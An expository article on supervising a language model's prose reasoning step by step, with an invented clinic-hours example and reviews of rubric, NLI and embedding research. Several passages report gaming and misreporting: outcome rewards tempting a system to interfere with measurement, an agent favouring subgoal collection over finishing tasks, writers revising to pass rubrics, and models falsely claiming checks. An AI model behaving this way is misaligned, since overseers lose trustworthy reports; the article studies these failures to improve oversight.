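# Checking a language model's natural-language work step by step without a formal specification

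## What a step check tests when there is no formal specification

Step checking is a way to supervise a language model's written work. A supervisor divides an answer into small steps and gives a verdict on each step and on how it depends on the others, rather than accepting or rejecting the answer as a whole. Much of the research on the method concerns mathematics, where a line of working is right or wrong and the researchers usually know the final answer. Nobody can prove or test the conclusion of a recommendation, a reading of a contract or an argument in a research paper. A supervisor can still check the steps in such work, but first has to decide what each verdict is about.

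### What formal verification needs

Engineers use formal verification to prove that a system, usually software or a chip design, does what it should. They need a formal specification, which states what counts as correct precisely enough for a program to decide whether an output meets it. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification could be that the output holds exactly the numbers in the input, in ascending order. Engineers then prove that the system meets the specification for every allowed input or, as a weaker check, test it on selected inputs.

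The check depends on that statement being correct. If the statement leaves out the clause about holding the same numbers, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, since an empty list is never out of order. Once the specification is right, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a nearly pure example of this independence. Multiplying the proposed prime factors of a large number shows whether they produce it, no matter who supplied them.

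If a model advises a clinic's manager that "The clinic should open at 10:00", a program could check some things around that sentence, such as the arithmetic. But advice can pass every such check and still be bad. To specify good advice in full, someone would have to state beforehand how many missed appointments are worth an hour of opening time and what the clinic owes to patients who can only come before work, and people who run clinics will disagree about both.

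*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus at once, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Supervision becomes difficult when human judgement on a task is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give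 it up.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), attributes the sciences' good record of agreement and progress to experiment and the formal methods of mathematics. He considers the record much weaker in philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where neither is much help and people fall back on "just thinking about it". A one-off recommendation is often similarly hard to check, because a manager who follows it seldom learns what would have happened otherwise.

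### The parts of a step check, and an example

Take an invented example, with invented figures. A clinic's manager asks a language model how to reduce missed appointments, and the model returns five steps:

1. Patients missed 180 of 1,000 appointments.
2. Of those 180, 108 (60%) were before 10:00.
3. So patients miss early appointments more often.
4. Opening at 10:00 would cut missed appointments by more than half.
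5. The clinic should open at 10:00.

The writer is the model that produced this text. The supervising layer sets the milestones and judges the steps, and it can be a person, a program, another model or a mix of these. The checker is the part of the supervising layer that gives a verdict on a step. A step is a piece of the output small enough to get its own verdict. Here, each numbered sentence is a step. A milestone is a state the work must reach, and the supervising layer sets it before the writer starts the part that should reach it. For example, the manager might have required the writer to compare the rates at which patients miss early and late appointments before proposing any opening hours.

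A link is the relation between a step and the earlier steps or sources it relies on. For example, step 2 relies on the clinic's records, and step 3 relies on steps 1 and 2. A premise is a statement that a step relies on but does not establish. The checker makes an error when it rejects a sound step (a false alarm) or accepts an unsound one (a miss).

Accepting step 3 would be a miss, because it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Step 2 gives the share of missed appointments that were early, while step 3 makes a claim about the share of early appointments that patients missed. Getting from one to the other requires the total number of early appointments, which none of the steps gives. If there were 600, patients missed 108 of 600 early appointments and 72 of 400 later ones, a rate of 18% for both. The time of day would then have made no difference, and most missed appointments would have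 been early only because most appointments were early.

Whether step 3 is true depends on *N*, the number of the 1,000 appointments that were early. The early rate is 108/*N* and the late rate is 72/(1,000 − *N*), so the early rate is higher exactly when *N* is below 600. At 300 early appointments, the rates are 36% and about 10%, and step 3 is true. At 800, they are 13.5% and 36%, and the opposite is true. All of these cases are consistent with steps 1 and 2.

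Step 4 can be false even when step 3 is true. Subtracting the 108 early misses leaves 72, a cut of 60%, but if the clinic moves its early patients to later hours, some of them will miss those appointments too. If they miss them at the existing late rate, the new total for a clinic with *N* early appointments is 1,000 × 72/(1,000 − *N*). This falls below 90, half of the present figure, only when *N* is under 200. In the clinic with 300 early appointments, step 3 is true, but missed appointments would fall only from 180 to about 103, a cut of 43%, so step 4 is false. In the clinic with 600, they would not fall at all. The clinic could instead abolish the early appointments, which would eliminate all 108 misses, but with 600 early appointments it would also lose the 492 that patients kept.

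Step 5 needs a different kind of premise. It assumes that fewer missed appointments are worth the loss of the early hours, which is a value judgment that counting appointments can't establish.

### Five questions about a step

A checker could test whether one of these steps is related to the earlier ones, consistent with them, entailed by them, true, or useful for the task. Tools and datasets often combine several of these tests into a single score, although a step can pass one and fail another.

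Two passages are related if they are about the same things, even if neither supports the other. All five clinic steps easily pass a relatedness check because each is about appointments and when patients keep them. *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli et al., 2014) presented SICK, a collection of sentence pairs that crowd workers labelled in two separate ways. They scored how related the sentences were on a five-point scale, and they recorded whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017), which used the 9,927 SICK pairs, reports that contradictory pairs tended to score slightly above the average for relatedness. This is less odd given that two sentences have to share a subject to contradict each other. For example, "Of those 180, 108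 were before 10:00" and "Of those 180, 108 were after 10:00" differ by one word and cannot both be true.

A step is consistent with the earlier ones if all of them could be true together. Many consistent steps are still unsupported, which is why datasets of this kind have a third label, neutral. *Sentence Pair Scoring* (2016) defines it as the label for a pair in which one sentence neither proves nor disproves the other. Step 3 is neutral because steps 1 and 2 hold with either 500 or 600 early appointments, while step 3 is true with 500 and false with 600. A checker that searches only for contradictions will therefore accept it.

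This gap is easy to miss because researchers use the word "validity" for both properties. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for scoring a model's reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that some researchers call a step valid only if the previous steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. Two checkers could therefore give opposite verdicts on the validity of the same step, each correct by its own definition.

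In the strict sense, earlier statements entail a later one if it must be true whenever they are. An entailed statement is also consistent with the earlier ones, provided they do not already conflict among themselves. In a looser, everyday sense, entailment means that a reader who accepted the earlier statements would conclude that the later one is true. Most arguments in prose can meet only the looser standard, because writers leave out what they expect readers to fill in, and readers differ about how much may be left out. Lee and Hockenmaier treat a missing premise as a separate fault, a lack of coherence. Their example is a solution that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier line has produced a 42. They add that judgements of this fault are subjective. Annotators on one project marked the statement that a part of something is present in that thing as a necessary step, while annotators on another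 project marked it as dispensable. The looser standard is also risky for step 3, because confusing the two percentages is a common mistake, and a hurried reader may well reach the same conclusion as the writer. Translating the steps into a logical language that a program can check restores the strict standard, but only for the steps that can be translated.

A step can follow logically from earlier ones and still be false. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe an answer that gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from these figures, but the one for Texas is wrong. They therefore split the labelling into two jobs. Annotators who judged the logic assumed that every stated fact was correct, while those who judged the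 facts compared single steps with Wikipedia paragraphs.

The paper's results show that the same answers can score very differently depending on what is checked. The main part of the dataset contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. The annotators marked 98.6% of the steps as relevant to the question, so a supervisor who measured only relevance would have thought the answers nearly perfect. The paper reports that 87.5% of the steps that drew an inference were logically correct, though its own counts (1,063 of 1,250) give 85%. The retrieved paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the steps that stated a fact.

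That last figure measures support rather than truth. When Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps by hand, 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the 21 true steps, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed further knowledge to connect it with the claim, such as what the letters ACM stand for. A checker that rejected every unsupported step would have wrongly rejected more than half of that sample. A checker can also accept a false step because the source that supports it is wrong.

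Whether a false step is a factual error or a logical error can depend on its context. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the material given to the model includes the correct year, 1955, the step is a factual error because it contradicts its source. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is a logical error because it doesn't follow from them. A checker that is good at catching one kind of error may not be good at catching the other. Across the checkers tested on the dataset of Jacovi and colleagues, the survey found only a weak correlation between the scores for the two tasks.

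Usefulness is the hardest of the five to judge without a known answer. "Two of the clinic's rooms face north" may be true but would not help the manager. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two ways to measure what they call utility. One checks whether the step belongs to a known correct solution, and the other estimates how likely the writer is to reach the correct answer from that point. Both require a known correct answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, which helps distinguish the kinds of failure. But its grading form also has an input field labelled "gold", the usual name for a reference answer, which the clinic's manager does not have. The supervising layer can judge a step's usefulness only against the milestone the step was supposed to serve, and that milestone is somebody's judgement about what the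 task requires.

Unsound steps can also produce a correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that such cases matter most where people use the intermediate steps, in teaching or in software that acts on them, because one wrong step can do damage even if the answer is right.

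Human labellers do not provide a firm standard for these questions either. Jacovi and colleagues collected five annotations for each item from people they had selected and trained over three pilot rounds. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators scored 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no majority label. Written instructions help define what a verdict means, but much less precisely than a formal specification would.

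### Where the idea came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case for checking steps in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. They claimed almost no novelty and mainly credited Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Holden Karnofsky, who took up the idea later that year, also said he got it mainly from Christiano, according to *Thoughts on process based supervision*.

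They describe a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based systems. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole by the quality of its final result. A process-based system divides the task in a way people can understand, and its reasoning steps are supervised directly. For example, developers could train an adviser on business decisions using the returns from its past decisions, which is outcome-based, or train it to propose what a human supervisor, with good tools for examining the proposal, approves in advance, which is process-based.

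Their first argument is that many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, government policy and theoretical research, have no outcomes to learn from, or none that arrive in time. People already trust conclusions of this kind because of the reasoning behind them. For example, archaeologists date the earliest stone tools from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they work out from minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field when the sediment was deposited. Nobody will ever observe that date directly. The argument depends on somebody reducing the long task to short ones that are meaningful on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem.

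The second argument is that rewarding outcomes encourages gaming. An outcome measure is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system optimised against it will find ways to score well that nobody wanted, including interfering with the measurement. If supervisors never reward the measured outcome, that incentive goes away. Ought conceded that past results favoured outcome-based training on performance, since end-to-end training had beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later reported better reliability from a reward model trained on steps, but cautioned that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. People disagree about whether training on step verdicts simply gives a model something else to game.

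Carlsmith uses the word "process" differently. He separates output-focused evaluation, which examines the thing produced, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, a reader can work through its claims or look into the reputation of the professors and the quality of the peer review. Reading the clinic's five steps and redoing the arithmetic is output-focused, because the steps are part of what the writer handed over, though Ought would call it supervision of process. A process-focused check in Carlsmith's sense would look at how developers trained the writer or how its past advice turned out.

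In practice people mix the two, and what they conclude from an output often depends on what they know about its source. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could easily invent it. Language models easily produce detailed and consistent text, so five steps that are consistent with each other are weaker evidence than they would be from a witness who found lying difficult.

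In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith counts an independent auditor's report on a solar cell as evidence about the cell, but not a report from an auditor whom the manufacturer pays and staffs. Similarly, a second language model can serve as an independent checker only to the extent that its mistakes are not correlated with those of the model that wrote the work. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training to make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of human researchers.

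Carlsmith also points out that trust in any forecast is process-focused in one respect, because nobody can inspect the future. Step 4 is a forecast. Before the clinic changes its hours, the manager can examine the premises of step 4 and check the writer's record, for instance by giving it old scheduling questions whose results the clinic already knows. To rely on that record for a new question, the manager has to assume that the writer doesn't behave differently when it can tell that people can't check its answer.

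## Setting milestones and dividing the work into steps

The clinic's manager could have avoided most of the trouble with step 3 by asking for the missing comparison before asking for advice. People who know a job can usually say what an adviser should establish before recommending anything. Milestones put those requirements in writing, so the supervising layer can check more than whether the finished text sounds convincing.

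### Working back from the end product

The supervising layer can derive the milestones as follows:

1. State the end product, including who will use it and for what decision.
2. List what the work must establish before anyone can rely on that product. Do the same for each item on the list, until only records, sources and openly stated assumptions remain.
3. Write each item as a question with three possible answers: yes, no and cannot tell.
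4. Name the evidence that would settle each question.
5. Record which milestones depend on which.

For the clinic, the end product is a recommendation about opening hours that the manager can accept or reject. It depends on a forecast of missed appointments under the new hours and an account of what the clinic would lose. The forecast depends on a comparison of the early and late rates, which depend on four counts.

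| Milestone | Evidence that would settle it | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A. Does the work give the numbers of early and late appointments, and how many of each patients missed? | The query to the clinic's records and the counts it returned | None |
| B. Does it compare the rates of missed early and late appointments? | Two divisions, using the counts from A | A |
| C. Does it forecast missed appointments under the new hours, including those of patients who move to a later time? | The calculation, with a reason for the rate it assumes for those patients | B |
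| D. Does it state what the clinic would lose by closing before 10:00? | The number of early appointments that patients kept, and what those patients say about coming later | A |
| E. Does the recommendation weigh C against D by a standard that the manager has set? | The manager's own statement of that standard | C, D |

The example answer fails A because it never gives the number of early appointments. It therefore fails B too, and the supervising layer can send the work back before the writer produces a forecast.

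Milestone B is for the writer to compare the rates. Wording it as "show that patients miss early appointments more often" would assume the conclusion. A correct comparison that finds no difference also meets the milestone, even though it removes the case for opening later.

"Cannot tell" is a separate answer because it calls for a different response. If the writer reports two rates without saying where they came from, the supervising layer has to see the records before it can accept or reject the rates. The dependencies show how far an error spreads. If the counts in A are wrong, B to E all need new verdicts, whereas an error in D doesn't change the verdicts on B and C.

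*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave similar instructions to people writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a finished answer. Each rubric had two to ten yes-or-no items, and each item was limited to one requirement so that a grader could check it separately. The writers also included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes for a walking tour for elderly people.

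### Who writes the milestones

A person who knows the job can include what the request leaves unsaid, such as that some of the clinic's patients can only come before work. But each new task takes more of that expert's time. The model writing the answer can produce a list in seconds and fit it to the way it plans to work. But its list will tend to have the same gaps as its answer, since a model that confuses a share of missed appointments with a rate is unlikely to include the rate in its list. Another model may not make that mistake, but it also has to guess what the manager left out.

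Most measurements of how well models guess come from rubrics, which are used to grade finished answers, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about milestones. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded the better one. They had language models choose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with a human rubric. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in 57.3% of pairs without a rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the models' own. The researchers deliberately kept pairs that mislead graders, for instance because the worse answer was longer, so these percentages would probably be higher for ordinary answers.

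Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. The paper calls these hallucinations, although a criterion the annotators left out isn't necessarily bad. Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy went from 48.0% with four to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with only two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it had generated.

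Some human input at the start seems to help. The method that recovered the most criteria in *RubricBench* begins with general criteria that people curated. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared the scores that answers received under generated and human rubrics. The rank correlations ranged from 0.331 to 0.545, where 1 would mean the same ranking, and were highest when the model first retrieved existing rubrics for similar questions.

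*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides the labour further for questions in financial research. Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as acceptable evidence and how to do calculations. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values and drafts the rubric. Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, then reopens every source and recalculates every value. If the two can't produce a rubric that passes a set of coded rules, the program stops and requests human help.

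On three financial benchmarks, these rubrics contained 61%, 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value. Rubrics from the best of five simpler methods contained 33%, 33% and 46%. When the researchers removed the review stages, the share on the first benchmark fell from 61% to 42%. Three analysts compared 45 pairs of rubrics without knowing the source, and each preferred the generated ones overall, but they worked for the organisation that built the system, so outside experts might judge differently.

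For the clinic, these results favour having someone who has run clinics write the general requirements, such as "compare rates, not counts", and having a model turn them into questions about the task. The manager should still read the questions, because a missing one is much easier to spot in a list of five than in a finished report.

### When to fix the milestones and when to check them

If the supervising layer writes the milestones after seeing the work, it may just describe what the writer happened to do. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their annotators write from the request alone. Before any research begins, Lee and colleagues' system divides 100 points equally among the things a question asks for, so its findings can't influence the initial weighting.

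Fixed milestones can also become obsolete. If the clinic's records show that nearly all the missed appointments belong to patients who never received a reminder, the useful question is about reminders, and still requiring a forecast for new opening hours would waste time. A sensible compromise is to allow changes only to milestones the writer hasn't started, and to require a written reason and approval from someone else. Similarly, Lee and colleagues let a reviewing model move points after the research, but it has to name the problem that the change fixes, and a fresh session has to confirm the result.

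When to check is a separate choice. Checking each step before the next begins stops the writer from building a forecast, a budget and a staff rota on a wrong rate. But it slows the work down, and the checker may reject a step for lacking something that the next paragraph would have supplied. Checking at the end takes less effort and lets the checker read everything in context, but by then an early error may have spoiled most of the work. The record of dependencies helps with this choice. In the clinic example, everything rests on A, so A should be checked straight away, while the check on D can wait until the manager reads the draft.

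### How large a step should be

Between milestones, the supervising layer has to divide the text into steps. A small step is easier to judge because it contains less to overlook, but it is also separated from its context. For example, "Of those 180, 108 (60%) were before 10:00" is hard to interpret without the sentence before it. Smaller steps also require more verdicts, which makes at least one false alarm more likely.

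*Graph of Verification*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, separates the choice of how much text gets a single verdict from the choice of how much earlier text the checker sees. The method treats a solution as a graph with arrows from each premise to the statements that depend on it. It orders the statements so that premises come before conclusions, then groups them into blocks. A block can be a single statement, a paragraph or the whole solution. A language model judges the blocks one at a time, stopping if it rejects one.

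One experiment tested checking one statement at a time, using triangles of sums. A program starts with a row of four-digit numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to form the next row, until one number remains. Each triangle had a 50% chance of containing one wrong digit. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct triangles that the checker accepted and the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error, so it is low if either share is low. On triangles with eight starting numbers and 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately. On triangles of this size, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored only 70.7 even when it checked each addition separately, down from 97.1 on triangles with a single addition.

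Addition suits small steps unusually well, because each check needs only two numbers. For solutions in prose, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a block and showed the checker all the paragraphs it had already accepted. They used ProcessBench, a set of model-written mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The table gives three of their results on olympiad-level problems.

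| Checker | Sound solutions accepted, whole text | Sound solutions accepted, by paragraph | First error found, whole text | First error found, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 74.9% | 25.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% | 84.0% | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 90.0% | 64.6% | 30.9% | 57.0% |

Across six models and three sets of problems, checking by paragraph found more of the first errors in all 18 comparisons. In 10 of them, it also accepted fewer of the sound solutions. For Llama 3.3-70B on the olympiad problems, the false alarm rate rose from 10% to about 35%. Whether finding more errors justifies the extra false alarms depends on what happens after a rejection. Many false alarms are acceptable if a clinic manager only has to reread a paragraph, but not if a program discards the work.

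The method also beat PARC, an earlier system that picks out the premises each step needs and shows the checker only those. Fang and colleagues think that picking out premises is unreliable in loosely written text. This is plausible, but they took PARC's figures from a public statement by its authors instead of running it themselves. Their experiments on prose compare paragraphs with whole solutions but not with single sentences, and the models are several generations old. For work like the clinic's, it is reasonable to start by treating each paragraph as one step and giving the checker everything before it as context. The supervisor can then split any paragraph whose claims might deserve different verdicts.

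### Deciding that the work has reached a milestone

If a checker asks the language model that wrote the text whether it compared the rates, the model can easily answer yes even if it didn't. A log of the model's query to the clinic's records, with the counts it returned, is much better evidence, as long as other software keeps the log and the model can't edit it. The log still doesn't show that the model ran the right query or used the result, so the checker has to compare the figures in the log with those in the text.

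The triangle experiment gives a reason to distrust such reports. Fang and colleagues told the whole-triangle checkers to examine every equation. The models appeared to do so in their written reasoning, but they missed many of the errors.

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) judged milestones from records of actions by agents, which are models that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. Before each run, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the task and a screenshot of the starting page and wrote four milestones, or subgoals. Its instructions included two worked examples for each kind of website, in random order so that it didn't learn a fixed sequence. For a request to report the total of an invoice, it wrote: go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details, and identify the total.

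The system marks each subgoal as 1 if the agent has reached it and 0 if not. At every step, the agent reviews its screenshots and action log to decide which subgoals it has achieved, whether it has completed the current one, and which ones remain. In one example, the task is to review a to-do list and open the first item. The agent marks "navigate to the To-Do list page" as complete because the log records its arrival at that address. It marks "review the list" as complete because its own earlier reasoning had listed the items. The second judgment is much weaker because it relies on the agent's own account, and the same model does the work and judges it.

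The benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on shopping, forum, map and software-project websites (although the paper's per-site counts add up to 155). Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23.0% of the tasks without subgoals and 32.1% with them, a gain of about 15 tasks. The share of runs that got stuck partway fell from 48% to 40%, while the share that ended with a wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 12%. The checks took an average of 16.7 seconds per step. Limiting reasoning to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) per step cut this to about 6.5 seconds, but the success rate was only about 24%.

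Wang and colleagues also used subgoals to train a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with a method they call MiRA. A checker goes through recorded runs and notes when the agent reached each subgoal. The system then gives every step of a successful run a progress value between 0 and 1. If the agent reached subgoal *j* at step *t<sub>j</sub>* and the next one at step *t<sub>j+1</sub>*, the progress at a step *t* between them is

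(*j* + (*t* − *t<sub>j</sub>*) / (*t<sub>j+1</sub>* − *t<sub>j</sub>*)) / *K*,

where *K* is the number of subgoals. With three subgoals, the first reached at step 2 and the second at step 4, progress at step 3 is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The final subgoal counts as complete only when the run ends, so that the value keeps rising while the agent finishes off the task. A separate model learns to predict these values. In training, the agent receives the usual reward for completing the task plus 0.3 times each change in predicted progress.

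The trained agent completed 43.0% of the tasks. Without the progress model but with the rest of the training, it completed about 35%, so the subgoals added roughly eight points. The paper's summary gives a rise from 6.4% to 43.0%, which is measured from the model before any training. Imitating example runs had already raised its score to 30.9%.

### How milestones fail

A wrong or missing milestone can make a checker prefer the worse answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for code that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and define a smaller set of cases. The generated rubric required full coverage and particular software libraries that the user hadn't requested, so an answer that explained the problem failed and one that falsely claimed to handle everything passed.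 In another case, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the generated rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3%. An extra milestone to check whether the writer can do the task as stated, with the information provided, would have helped in both cases.

The writer can also take a good route that the milestones don't include. Because the benchmark's own rules decide which runs succeed, Wang and colleagues could test how well their subgoals predicted success. The share of subgoals reached predicted it fairly well. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run would have the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. But in about 40% of the successful runs, the checker marked at least one of the four subgoals as incomplete, so a supervisor who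 required all four would have rejected those runs. Some of these cases may be the checker's mistakes, but the researchers mainly attribute them to valid alternative paths.

A milestone should describe what the work has to establish, not how, so that other methods remain possible. The milestone "Does the work show whether missed appointments depend on the time of day?" would allow a method that B excludes, such as a trial in which the clinic moves some patients to later hours. But this broader question is harder to judge consistently. Lee and colleagues handle a related problem by listing several accepted values when a financial term has more than one defensible definition. An answer can use any of the definitions but can't switch between them partway through.

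Work can also satisfy the wording of a milestone without serving its purpose. A writer could reach milestone B by calculating two rates correctly, then ignore them in its recommendation. Wang and colleagues report that their automatic judge often accepted a run because the agent had reached the right final page, without checking the details of its answer. In a separate test, they found that the success rate rose from 30.9% with no progress reward to 36.4% when the reward had a weight of 0.3, but fell to 25.5% at a weight of 0.8, as the agent learned to put collecting subgoals ahead of completing the task.

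Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, measured how much an answer improves when it is edited to meet model-generated criteria. They had GPT-5.6 Terra answer 105 health questions that came with expert-written rubrics. The same model then edited each answer, changing as little as possible, until it passed every item of a generated rubric. The researchers counted the expert criteria that each answer newly passed and subtracted those it newly failed. Answers edited to meet rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve by the experts' criteria, while those edited to meet rubrics from Claude Opus 5 showed a small but statistically significant improvement.

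When the model instead edited answers to fail the generated criteria, the effect was much larger, and scores on the expert rubrics fell substantially. On this evidence, a supervisor can use generated milestones to notice when work has got worse, but should be wary of taking a full set of yes answers as a sign that the work is good, particularly when the writer can see the list and revise until every answer is yes.

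## Comparing a step with what came before and with the step expected

Once the supervising layer has its milestones and steps, it has to test the links between them. The tests that use the fewest resources compare two pieces of text automatically. A program can check whether they are about the same thing, classify whether one follows from the other, or compare a step with the version someone expected.

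### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model, called an encoder, computes from a text. Developers train the encoder so that texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions, like arrows drawn from the same spot. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

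where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, which means that they are at right angles. Only an arrow in exactly the opposite direction, such as (−3, −4), gives −1.

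*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early set of 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, uses cosines to test whether a step is grounded in the problem. It compares each step with the most similar sentence in the problem statement and rescales the cosine as (1 + cosine)/2. A perfect match scores 1, and a step whose vector is at right angles to that of its best match scores 0.5. Averaging over all steps gives a score for the whole solution.

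This kind of test is designed to detect off-topic steps. In the clinic example, "Two of the clinic's rooms face north" should be less similar to the manager's question than steps 2 and 3 are. Steps 2 and 3 would both pass any test of relatedness, so cosine similarity can't be used to detect that step 3 is unsupported.

### Sentences and their negations

Negating a sentence doesn't reverse the direction of its embedding vector. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People had rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine encoders gave the original sentence a higher cosine similarity with its negation than with this paraphrase, and the ninth gave 0.95 for both.

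Cao then tested many more sentence pairs from a standard collection that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence in each pair, and Cao used the encoders to measure whether the negation or the second sentence had the higher cosine similarity to the first. The negation was closer in 99% of pairs that people had rated as very different. It was still closer in about 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which means the sentences say roughly the same thing but differ in some details. The second sentence was usually closer only among the most similar pairs, where it was closer in 77% of cases. A supervisor who accepted every step above some level of similarity would therefore accept many steps that contradict their source.

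Part of this result comes from the rating scale. Cao points out that the definitions human raters follow are mainly about topic, and a sentence shares its topic with its negation. An encoder that learned from such ratings is doing roughly what its developers trained it to do when it scores the two as similar.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations (2025)* also gives a contradictory pair with a high cosine similarity, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields (2026)*, two long sentences about grants are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. This is a single pair, but it shows that one small word can have little effect on the cosine similarity of long passages.

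An embedding may contain information about negation that the cosine doesn't capture well. *Similarity Is Not Logic (2026)* examined encoders that compare captions with pictures. Adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across phrases, but the comparison with pictures largely failed to reflect this shift. The cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding. As a remedy, Cao measured which terms do most to rank a paraphrase above a negation and gave them more weight. This significantly improved the encoders' handling of negation, but Cao recommends the weights only for tasks where negation matters, because searching for documents on a topic needs the original balance. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* instead retrains the encoder on examples written by a language model.

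These tests changed a negation rather than a number, so they don't show how well an encoder separates "108 were before 10:00" from "180 were before 10:00". A supervisor has little reason to rely on embeddings for that anyway, because a program can extract the figures from both passages and compare them directly.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A classifier takes both texts and returns a probability for each of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. It learns from sentence pairs that people have labelled.

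Entailment, unlike cosine similarity, depends on which text comes first. "Patients missed 108 appointments before 10:00" entails "Patients missed some appointments before 10:00", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Checking both directions separates a paraphrase from a weaker or stronger claim. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares claims by entailment in both directions because cosine similarity can be high even for contradictory claims.

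In the clinic example, the correct label for step 2 with step 1 as the premise is neutral, since the 180 missed appointments could have been at any time of day. This isn't a fault, because step 2 reports a new count from the records. If the premise is the relevant entry in the records, the label should be entailment. Step 3 is also neutral with steps 1 and 2 as the premise, as long as "more often" refers to rates, but here it is a fault because the writer presented the step as a conclusion by beginning it with "So". The supervising layer therefore needs the claimed basis of a step to determine whether a neutral label matters. The classifier could also wrongly label step 3 as entailment, since it was trained on the judgments of ordinary readers, who often confuse the two percentages.

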